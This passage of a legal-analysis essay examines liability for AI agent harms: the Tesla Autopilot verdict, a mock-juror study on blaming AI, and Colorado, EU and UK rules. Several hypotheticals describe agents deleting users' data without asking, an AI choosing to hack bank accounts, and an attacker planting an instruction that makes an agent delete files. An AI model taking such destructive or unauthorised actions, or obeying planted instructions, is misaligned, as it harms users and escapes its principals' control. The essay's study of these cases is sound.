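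The division of fault may still affect the punitive award through Florida's statutory cap. Tesla argues that the cap is three times its share of the compensatory damages, or about $127.7 million. If the cap were instead three times the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the jury's punitive award would stand. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of fault moved from McGee to Tesla would add $1.29 million to Tesla's compensatory damages and $3.87 million to the cap.

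| Punitive damages | Total that Tesla pays |
| --- | --- |
| $200 million, as the jury decided | $242.6 million |
| $127.7 million, three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| $42.6 million, equal to Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| None | $42.6 million |

Only the first two totals exceed the $129 million that the jury said the victims had lost. So although punitive damages are not meant to compensate anyone, in this case they may determine whether the victims recover their full loss.

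The punitive damages made Tesla's refusal to settle expensive. The plaintiffs had offered to accept $60 million, according to Fortune. That was more than Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but less than a quarter of the final judgment.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom for judgment in its favour, a new trial or smaller damages. It pointed out that the jury had awarded Angulo $70 million, though the plaintiffs had requested $54 million. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. A case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have followed.

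Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's compensatory share. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety technology without adding others.

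The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that punitive damages are unavailable when a third party bears primary responsibility. Punishment would then depend on how fault is divided. That seems a poor rule where a company's marketing may have encouraged the user's carelessness, because the more careless the user became, the safer the company would be from punishment.

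The group has a stronger argument in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because it found that the technology was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom thought *Banner* was different because it arose at an earlier stage and had less evidence of what Tesla knew. If the Eleventh Circuit disagrees with Bloom, it could uphold Tesla's liability but strike the punitive damages, and Tesla would owe only $42.6 million.

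### What carries over to software agents

Agents that ask for approval can produce a record much like McGee's strikeouts. Suppose a scaffold maker's logs show that a customer approves every request within a second, including deletions. The company then knows that the safeguard isn't working for that customer, as Tesla could have known about McGee. It could require a typed explanation or block the riskiest commands, and a jury could fault it for doing neither.

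Similarly, a company that advertises that its agent can work unattended will find it harder to blame a customer for leaving it unattended, even if its terms of service tell customers to check everything. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault despite the warnings in its manual and on the dashboard.

The data dispute would probably be worse with an agent, because an outside researcher cannot recover logs that exist only on a supplier's servers.

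McGee's 67% share should not carry over directly to users of AI agents. Traffic law required McGee to watch the road, and he knew that, but no similar law requires someone who asks an agent to book a gym class to watch each step. An ordinary user should therefore usually bear a smaller share than McGee did.

The victims' injuries also made their claims easier to bring. The economic loss rule does not block claims for death or bodily injury, and strict product liability covers both. American courts generally do not award punitive damages for breach of contract, the main claim open to PocketOS.

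Tesla made the car and the software, wrote the warnings and held the data. With an AI agent, several companies might split those roles. If three companies had each been 11% at fault in Tesla's place and one had gone bankrupt, the victims would have lost another $14.2 million under Florida's rule. Punitive damages would also have been harder to win, because one company might have written the misleading advertisement while another held the logs that showed the danger.

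Finally, Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing off the road and bore none of the fault. The owner of a badly secured system has a weaker claim to be free of fault. If the jury had put 20% of the fault on the victims and divided the rest between the driver and Tesla in the same proportions, Tesla would have owed about $34.1 million in compensatory damages.

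## The mock-juror experiment: where blame placed on the AI goes

The jury in *Benavides* could assign fault to the driver and to Tesla, but not to Autopilot itself. Some jurors may have blamed the software anyway, and the verdict doesn't show whose share that blame was added to. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with an experiment in which mock jurors could at first assign blame to an AI system and then could not.

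The 199 participants were US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, whom the researchers found through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They first had to pass a short test on legal fault. Each then judged two of four invented cases, in three rounds:

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
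3. They learned how the law turns percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator on the screen showed what the victim could collect.

In every case the victim lost $100,000, and a single company, Z Inc., had both developed and deployed the AI.

### The shop that lost its records

One case closely resembles the real accidents. The owner of an online electronics shop persuades his neighbour, who runs a restaurant, to share a web server. The shop owner manages the server and stores both businesses' data on it without labels. The server company emails him twice to recommend its free backups, and he ignores both emails. Later the restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the shop's data.

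The agent finds the server full. It assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the shop, which cannot process orders and repairs for months.

As with PocketOS, an agent on a routine job irreversibly deleted data, and the victim had no separate backup. The user's login also gave access to somebody else's records, as in the venue example. Z Inc. could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files.

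In the second round, participants put an average of 41.2% of the fault on the shop owner. In one group of 51 participants, a third put between 50% and 70% on him. If a jury agreed with that third, he would recover no damages in a state that bars recovery at 50% fault.

The participants were much more consistent in ranking the parties by fault than in deciding how much fault each deserved. The researchers asked them whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When the answers counted more against one party than another, that party received at least as much fault 84% of the time. But when the answers were identical for two parties, their shares of fault were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Any single set of percentages for an agent's accident, including the illustrative ones for PocketOS and OpenAI, is therefore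 quite uncertain.

### How many people blamed the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36.3%) put some fault on the AI at least once. The rate differed a good deal between the cases.

| Case | What the AI did | Answers that blamed the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked manuscript | Reproduced an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded | 39.6% |
| Data loss | Deleted a shop's records without asking | 37.1% |
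| Fake kidnapping | Made one of several fake recordings, perhaps not the one a scammer used | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | Gave a safe diet plan with a warning to see a doctor | 9.5% |

People mostly blamed the AI when it had done something harmful. Whether they thought AI systems can plan or feel pain made little difference.

The mock jurors disagreed about how separate the AI was from the company. One participant put 65% of the fault for the lost shop data on the AI and saw no reason to blame Z Inc., which had not been directly involved in the deletion. Another put 35% on the AI but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. The first view is riskier for a victim because it clears the company most likely to have money.

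Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also found that people readily blame the machine. In their first experiment, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, where the user had ordered the hacking, the user received 87 and the AI 47. So people seem to blame whoever chose the harmful means, which is roughly where someone using Yao's method would also look.

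### Two ways to measure where the blame went

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript show why the amount of leakage depends on how it is measured. All three first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their answers differed from each other once they could no longer blame the AI.

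| | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage, absolute | Leakage, proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | None |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | About 17 points |

The absolute measure rests on the assumption that the deployer should take over the AI's whole 15%. The first participant gave the deployer all 15 points, while the second gave it 7 and split the other 8 between the victim and the user.

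The proportional measure assumes that the other three should share the AI's 15% in the ratio of their existing fault, 10 to 40 to 35. This brings their totals to about 12%, 47% and 41%, which is what the second participant answered. Only the third participant's answer raised the victim's and the user's fault relative to the deployer's.

Each record in the study is one participant's answers about one case. In 97 records, the participant had blamed the AI. The proportional measure excludes two of these because the participant had put all the fault on the AI, so there was no ratio to preserve.

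| Who received the leaked blame | Absolute measure | Proportional measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The victim only | 23 | 10 |
| The user only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

The right measure depends on whether a company should answer for everything its AI does. If it should, as an employer answers for an employee's carelessness on the job, then victims or users were worse off in 73% of these records. But the 27% figure better reflects what the participants thought, because someone who only scales up the remaining shares has not judged the victim more harshly. American courts and statutes usually divide an insolvent party's share in the same way.

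Leakage to victims was also fairly rare overall. Measured proportionally, it occurred in 13 records, or about 3% of the 389 in the analysis.

Some of this movement may have happened simply because participants were asked again. Every participant received the same instruction before the second round, so there was no comparison group to measure that effect. Real jurors also never start with the AI on the form, so they might settle on different percentages from people who have just had to take a share away from it. Only 36 of the 97 records that blamed the AI came from the data-loss case, the one case of the four about an agent.

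### Whether jurors bend the percentages to escape a harsh rule

The third round tested whether jurors change their findings when a small difference in fault has a large effect on the damages paid. A third of the participants learned two gradual rules, comparative negligence and several liability. The others learned one rule with a threshold and one gradual rule.

A 50% threshold can influence only jurors whose answers start near it. A juror who has put 10% of the blame on the victim has no reason to worry about it. The researchers therefore decided in advance which answers were close enough to the threshold, on the side that hurts the victim, to test the rule fairly.

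| Rule | Answers close enough | Answers that crossed in the victim's favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability for any deployer at fault | 58 of 68 | 2 |
| Joint and several liability for a deployer at least 51% at fault | 38 of 63 | 3 |
| No recovery for a victim at least 50% at fault | 27 of 69 | 3 |
| No recovery for a victim at fault at all | 14 of 58 | 1 |

One more answer crossed a threshold in the other direction. In total, 10 of 258 records (3.9%) crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not heard of a threshold. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself. Together, they made an answer that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

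Participants who crossed the threshold and explained why cited the facts of the case, not the money. One had assigned 20% of the fault to the novelist whose book was leaked. After learning that any fault at all would bar the novelist's claim, the participant lowered the share to zero and wrote, "I reexamined the reasonably foreseeable aspects of the victim's actions". On this new view, the novelist could not have foreseen what the editor would do.

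Another participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe everything. In explaining the change, the participant assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript was safe, a detail that was not in the case. A third gave almost the same explanation as before but lowered the shop owner's share from 50% to 49%, which raised the owner's possible recovery from nothing to $51,000.

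Nguyen and colleagues describe such participants as explaining away their changes. That seems likely for the last two, who settled on the first percentage that helped the victim. The first participant may have honestly reconsidered. The researchers also paid a $1 bonus for each explanation they ranked among the most persuasive 30%, which gave participants a reason to argue from the facts whatever their motive.

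### What real juries have done

Evidence from real trials suggests a much larger effect. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, some from states with pure comparative negligence and the rest from states that bar recovery by a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault.

| Fault that the jury put on the plaintiff | States without a threshold | States with a threshold |
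| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–39% | 50.0% of findings | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

After adjusting for the kind of claim, the parties and the state's population, Best and Donohue found that a threshold made a finding above 50% about 21.5 percentage points less likely. Nearly all the juries in threshold states probably knew about the threshold, because most of those states require or allow the judge to tell them.

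Part of this has an innocent explanation. People who know they were mostly to blame rarely sue in a state where they would get nothing, so fewer of their cases reach a jury. Best and Donohue accept this explanation for very high shares of fault, but they argue that it cannot explain the extra findings of 40% to 50% fault, since plaintiffs in close cases should also be more likely to settle or not sue.

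This argument is only partly convincing, because the table shows shares, not numbers of cases. If cases above 50% had disappeared, every other share would have risen in proportion. Findings of exactly 50% would have risen from 16.0% to about 18.9%, which is most of the way to 20.9%. But findings from 40% to 49% would have risen only to about 14.3%, well short of 19.5%. That gap is hard to explain unless some juries reduced the fault they assigned to plaintiffs to 50% or less.

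An older experiment had a similar result. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, showed 489 students a four-hour filmed trial about a road accident that left a sixteen-year-old driver with severe brain injuries. The students deliberated in 84 juries. Juries that did not know about a 51% bar on recovery assigned the defendants 34.4% of the fault on average, and juries that knew assigned them 44.0%. All the extra fault went to a food company whose truck had hit the girl's car. Its share rose from 16.3% to 29.3%, while the share of the other defendant, the State of Indiana, fell slightly. Of the students who knew about the bar, 37.6% admitted it had influenced them.

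Even so, the girl's average recovery was about the same whether or not juries had the information. Informed juries seemed to compensate her more often but award less each time. Best and Donohue found no significant difference in damages between the two kinds of state, so real juries may not offset more frequent awards with smaller ones.

The experiment's design probably explains why the 2026 participants changed their percentages less. They had already divided the fault twice before they heard about a threshold, and the survey reminded them of their previous answers. A real jury that knows about the threshold learns of it before agreeing on any number. The participants also worked alone at a computer, with nobody to argue that the shop owner deserved something. The rarity of crossings in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that juries in agent cases will ignore a threshold.

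Florida supplied 97 of Best and Donohue's 388 findings from states without a fault threshold. According to the Florida Senate, the state has since barred recovery by plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault, so more juries will now face a threshold.

### Whether joint and several liability would help

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for generative AI. If parties carelessly deployed or used such a system and together caused an indivisible harm, each should be jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon generally apply several liability to negligence but make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The European Union's new product liability rules also make companies that are liable for the same damage jointly liable.

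The three answers about the leaked manuscript show how much this would help. Suppose the editor who uploaded the novel cannot pay.

| Victim, deployer and user | The author collects under several liability | The author collects under joint and several liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under several liability, the author collects $25,000 less with the third participant's percentages than with the first's. Joint and several liability reduces the gap to $15,000. It offsets the blame shifted to the user, but not the 15 points shifted to the author, because a victim always bears their own share.

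Nguyen and colleagues admit that their proposal does nothing in the 23 records in which blame moved only to the victim. It would only partly help in the 17 in which blame moved to both. If the added blame pushed a victim's share past a state's threshold, no one would owe damages.

The proposal also depends on the jury finding the deployer careless. A juror who thinks the company had nothing to do with the AI deleting the files may put no fault on the company, which then owes nothing under either rule. The exception would change little for most agent accidents in California, because liability for economic loss is already joint there.

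It could also hurt users. If Z Inc. were a start-up that went bankrupt, the editor in the third row would owe the author $75,000 instead of $45,000. That is a heavy burden for an ordinary customer. An exception that covered only deployers would avoid this.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that jurors would not abuse the exception by inventing fault for an innocent company. They point out that very few participants raised the deployer's share from zero after learning about joint and several liability. But the researchers did not tell participants whether the user could pay. Inventing fault for the company helps the victim only if the user cannot pay, so participants had little reason to do it. Real jurors may well guess that a software company has more money than a restaurant owner.

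A more direct remedy would be to tell jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's. This would stop blame for that conduct from shifting to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the idea, which follows from comparing the AI to an employee, but do not commit to it. AB 316 does not go that far, because the California Civil Code still lets a company argue that the victim or the user was at fault.

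Such an instruction would have to name a company, and often more than one is involved. The experiment avoids this difficulty because Z Inc. is both the developer and the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues justify the simplification by saying that a developer and a deployer can divide the cost between themselves by contract. How they divide it matters less to a victim who is paid in full either way, but under several liability the victim bears any share that one of them cannot pay.

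Carro and Lagnado give some idea of how people might divide the blame. In one experiment, they split the AI that hacked the bank accounts into a language model, which planned the steps, and a tool, which carried them out. Participants gave the tool an average blame score of 79, the model 70 and the user 28. The user had received 50 when the AI was a single system. Adding a developer that had skipped its safety tests also lowered the user's blame, but hardly changed the AI's.

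Participants in those experiments rated each party separately, so one party's blame did not have to fall when another's rose. If juries react the same way, a user would do better in a case like PocketOS, where different companies made the model and the scaffold, than in one where a single company supplied everything. The scaffold maker would probably receive more of the blame than the model developer.

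## Rules already written: Colorado, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Nguyen and colleagues' exception for generative AI is a proposal, but Colorado and the European Union have enacted rules on who pays when AI does harm. In the United Kingdom, a panel of legal experts has set out how English courts would probably decide such cases. The three texts differ on who pays and on which kinds of harm they cover.

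To compare them, suppose a woman subscribes to an agent that tidies her laptop. A small software company built the scaffold and sells the agent, and another firm trained the model. She clicks past the app's warning to back up her files first. The agent mistakes twelve years of family photos for duplicates and deletes them without asking. A specialist recovers them for 4,000, in dollars, euros or pounds depending on where she lives. Suppose also that a court would put 50% of the fault on the software company, 25% on the model developer and 25% on her.

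### Colorado: relative fault in discrimination claims

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's 2024 AI Act. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, thirteen days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies to "consequential decisions" made on or after January 1, 2027. These are decisions about a person's access to education, work, housing, loans, insurance, health care or government services, or about the terms on which these are offered.

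The act's rule on dividing fault, section 6-1-1707, covers only lawsuits alleging unlawful discrimination in such a decision, where automated technology materially influenced the outcome. In those lawsuits, "fault shall be allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault". The act creates no new right to sue, so the claimant must sue under existing anti-discrimination law. Much like California's AB 316, the act also prevents a defendant from using the technology as an excuse.

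"Developer" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere in this discussion, and includes anyone who sells the decision-making technology or makes a component intended for it. It can therefore cover both the scaffold maker and the model developer. But a component maker is not a developer if another company built the component into a decision tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A firm that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers could often rely on this exception, which would leave the fault to be divided between the scaffold maker and the deployer.

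A developer is also liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If an employer used a meeting-scheduling agent to rank job applicants, the agent's developer would not be liable under this section.

Suppose instead that an employer used a hiring agent as intended, a rejected applicant won $100,000, and a jury put 60% of the fault on the employer and 40% on the agent's maker. The section does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows. Colorado injury cases generally use several liability. If it applied here and the employer was bankrupt, the applicant would collect only the maker's $40,000.

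The jury may find these percentages hard to set because some discrimination claims do not require carelessness. A hiring test, for example, can be unlawful because of its effects alone, and the section lists no factors for comparing fault in such a case. The act offers some guidance elsewhere by requiring developers to tell deployers about a tool's known risks, limitations and harmful uses. A developer that found a bias and did not disclose it should bear a larger share.

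The rule on contracts may matter more than the rule on fault. A large supplier can often make its customers indemnify it, which undoes the jury's division of fault. Section 6-1-1707 voids an indemnity where it would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in a discriminatory decision. The hiring agent's maker would therefore have to pay its own $40,000, even if the employer had agreed to cover it. The section makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way. Both companies may still buy insurance.

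Section 6-1-1707 does not cover the woman whose photos were deleted, because the agent made no consequential decision about her and she has no discrimination claim. Under Colorado's ordinary negligence rules, she could collect $2,000 from the software company and $1,000 from the model developer, if neither the economic loss rule nor the companies' terms barred her claim.

### The European Union: strict liability for software

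The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) would help her much more. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and imposes strict liability. As Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the producer acted unreasonably.

The new rules count software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after release. An agent that permanently deletes family photos without asking probably fails this test. The warning about backups would not change that, because the directive's preamble states that a warning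 cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. In this case, the agent is the product and the model is a component. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the consumer can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one.

A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. This defence would decide much of the dispute between a model developer and a scaffold maker. If the developer told customers in the model's documentation to require approval for deletions, it could blame the software company for leaving that step out. The defence would be much weaker if the model confused originals with duplicates in every scaffold.

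When both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the woman could collect everything she is owed from whichever company has the money. Australia's rule for property damage is the opposite. The companies cannot exclude or limit this liability in their terms, so a clause like Cursor's, in which users accept all the risks, would not defeat her claim.

Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness in the product. Suppose an attacker had planted an instruction that made the agent delete the photos. An American jury might put 70% of the fault on the attacker, and under several liability the victim could not recover that share from the manufacturer. Under the directive, the manufacturer would still owe it.

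A court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was also at fault. The preamble gives the example of a person who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Ignoring a warning to make a backup seems similar. If the court reduced her claim by 25%, she would recover €3,000.

The company that pays her can then seek reimbursement from the other under national law. The directive has a special rule for makers of software components with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A manufacturer that built such a company's software into its product cannot recover from it if the manufacturer gave up that claim by contract. This could protect a three-person firm that wrote the agent's file-search tool. It does not protect the small company that sells the finished agent, which the woman would probably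 sue first.

### Proof and missing logs

Consumers rarely know why an agent did something. Under the directive, once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the new rules also contain several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

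| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule that guards against this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
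| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

When a user asks an agent to remove duplicates and it deletes originals, that looks like an obvious malfunction, so the woman might have to prove little more than what the agent did. In the mock-juror experiment, some people cleared the company because it had no direct part in a deletion. That reasoning would not help a manufacturer here, because it can be liable without having been careless.

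The presumption for undisclosed evidence partly achieves what Yao proposed for missing logs. But a company can be ordered to disclose only evidence it has, so the presumption probably does not apply to a supplier that never recorded the agent's steps.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. Financial loss alone is not enough, so Heyneman could not use the directive to recover what the Davos sponsorship cost him.

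The directive covers data more narrowly than other property. It covers a laptop unless its owner uses it exclusively for work, but it covers a file only if the owner does not use that file for work at all. If the woman had sold prints of some of the photos, she could not claim for those files. She also could not claim for data she could restore from a backup at no cost.

Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is also excluded. That might protect the volunteers behind a scaffold such as OpenClaw, but not a company that sold a product containing their code.

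A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for mistaken deletions, which are a well-known failure, though agents' unpredictability makes it tempting. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence.

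The new rules apply only to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected from December 9 in the original text. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Companies often replace the models behind their agents, so most agents on sale should come under the new rules fairly soon.

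### Which member states have enacted it

The EU directive requires each member state to change its own law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's August survey found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, Germany and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Wolf Theiss also lists Slovakia as having changed its law. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills.

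These delays affect consumers because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If the woman lived in a country that missed the deadline, the court would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it as consistently with the directive as possible. Some states may later pass laws that apply retroactively. Bulgaria's draft, for example, would apply to products from December 9 even if parliament passed it after that date.

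National laws implementing the directive should be nearly identical, because it mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. But Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### England: contract first, then negligence

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges, lawyers and academics, published its final statement on AI harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it in consultation with a wider group of experts. The statement does not bind courts, but they will probably take it seriously because the taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the country's most senior judges.

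The taskforce concluded that England needs no special liability law for AI. Contracts would settle most disputes between companies, and negligence would cover most of the rest. Strict liability has a small role because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers only physical products. According to Clyde & Co, the act may cover the AI built into a smart fridge but probably doesn't cover standalone software, which would leave the laptop agent outside it.

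That could change, because the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has said it will review the legal position of pure software, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, so a consumer in Belfast could have a strict-liability claim that a consumer in Liverpool lacks.

In England, the woman's best claim would be against the company that sold her the agent. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a seller of digital content may have to compensate a consumer when that content damages the consumer's other files, if reasonable care would have prevented the damage. The agent's lack of an approval step should help her prove this.

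She has no contract with the model developer, so she would have to prove negligence. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thinks developers or deployers are highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If the developer markets its model for agents that manage files, it would struggle to argue that a mistaken deletion was unforeseeable. It could still argue that the loss was purely financial, which English negligence law usually does not cover.

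Her own fault could reduce her damages but not eliminate them. The taskforce cites ignoring an AI system's warnings as an example, though it was thinking particularly of commercial users. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that people using AI outside business are less likely to be found negligent, so 25% may be too much for someone who clicked past one message.

### Contribution between the companies

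English law normally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible loss. A defendant that pays can claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 from anyone else liable for the same damage, and the court sets a fair amount. If both companies were liable to the woman and the software company paid her £3,000, it could recover £1,000 from the model developer, based on their two-to-one split of the fault.

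The taskforce applies the 1978 Act to a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust could then seek contribution from the developer.

The 1978 Act only helps if the other company was also liable to the victim. If the model developer owed the woman no duty, the software company would have to pay the full £3,000 unless its contract with the developer gave it a claim. A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to limit what they owe customers or to recover it from their suppliers. Colorado's ban on certain indemnities addresses a similar imbalance, but English law has no equivalent rule for AI suppliers.

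### When no single cause was necessary

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's lapse. This test can fail when several careless parties each add to the same harm. English courts sometimes accept instead that the defendant made a "material contribution" to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says this applies when no single party's contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. Courts have used it mainly for industrial disease and medical negligence, but the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

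*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one of them run by an AI system. They discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution past a threshold. The usual test might be enough here, since the river could have stayed below the threshold if only one plant had discharged waste. A case with three defendants better shows why the rule is needed.

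Suppose agents from three companies carelessly flood an online shop with requests, and each uses 60% of the server's capacity, so any two would crash it. Each company can truthfully argue that the crash would have happened without its agent, and under the usual test nobody would be liable. But the server would not have crashed if none of the three had sent requests. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives this as a condition of the rule that makes each company liable, along with the presence of several wrongdoers. If the shop lost £30,000 and could establish a duty of care, it could claim the full sum from any of the companies. That company could then seek contribution from the other two, and each would probably bear £10,000.

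The victims of the test intrusions could make a similar argument in England if agents from several developers had broken into the same system. The woman with the deleted photos does not need that argument, because either an approval step or a better model would have saved her files on its own.

Material contribution also does not help when nobody can explain what a model did. The taskforce mentions *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had breathed asbestos fibres at several jobs and nobody could show scientifically which exposure had caused their cancer. The court required only proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. English courts have not extended that approach beyond personal injury, so it is unlikely to help with lost data.

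Mandagere explains that English courts judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically when the defendant's own breach has made something hard to prove. The taskforce would apply this to a developer that should have recorded an agent's inputs but did not. English law is therefore more useful to a claimant than the EU presumption when the company never kept a log.

### What the woman would recover

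The table assumes that her claim succeeds against at least the software company and that her own fault reduces it by 25% everywhere.

| Where she lives | If both companies can pay | If the software company is bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, under ordinary negligence law | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| EU, if the model was also defective | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| EU, if only the rest of the agent was defective | €3,000 | Nothing |
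| England, if both companies are liable | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| England, if the model developer owed her no duty | £3,000 | Nothing |

Joint and several liability protects an injured person from another defendant's bankruptcy only if the model developer is also liable. The EU directive therefore helps her more than English law does mainly by making liability easier to prove, particularly against a company she never dealt with.

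### Federal proposals in the United States

The White House wants to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that this works better. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

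But existing law is weaker than Bessent describes. A developer usually owes nothing unless the victim proves carelessness or a defect, and the economic loss rule blocks many of the remaining claims. In a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might leave nobody liable. The administration's approach would also let states decide how to divide fault between developer and deployer, so the same accident would still have very different results in Alabama and California.

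On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. A plaintiff might cite this warning against a company that did not report an incident, but it does not give victims a new legal claim.

Several proposals in Congress would change the division:

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill** would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It could help organisations attacked by criminals who misuse a model, because those victims now struggle to show that the developer owed them any duty. It would do little for the woman with the deleted photos.
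- **Representative Lori Trahan's draft** would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A developer could no longer avoid paying by showing that it had tested its model thoroughly. This would move more of the loss from deployers to developers than the Hawley–Murphy bill would.
- **The AI LEAD Act**, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer would face a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.
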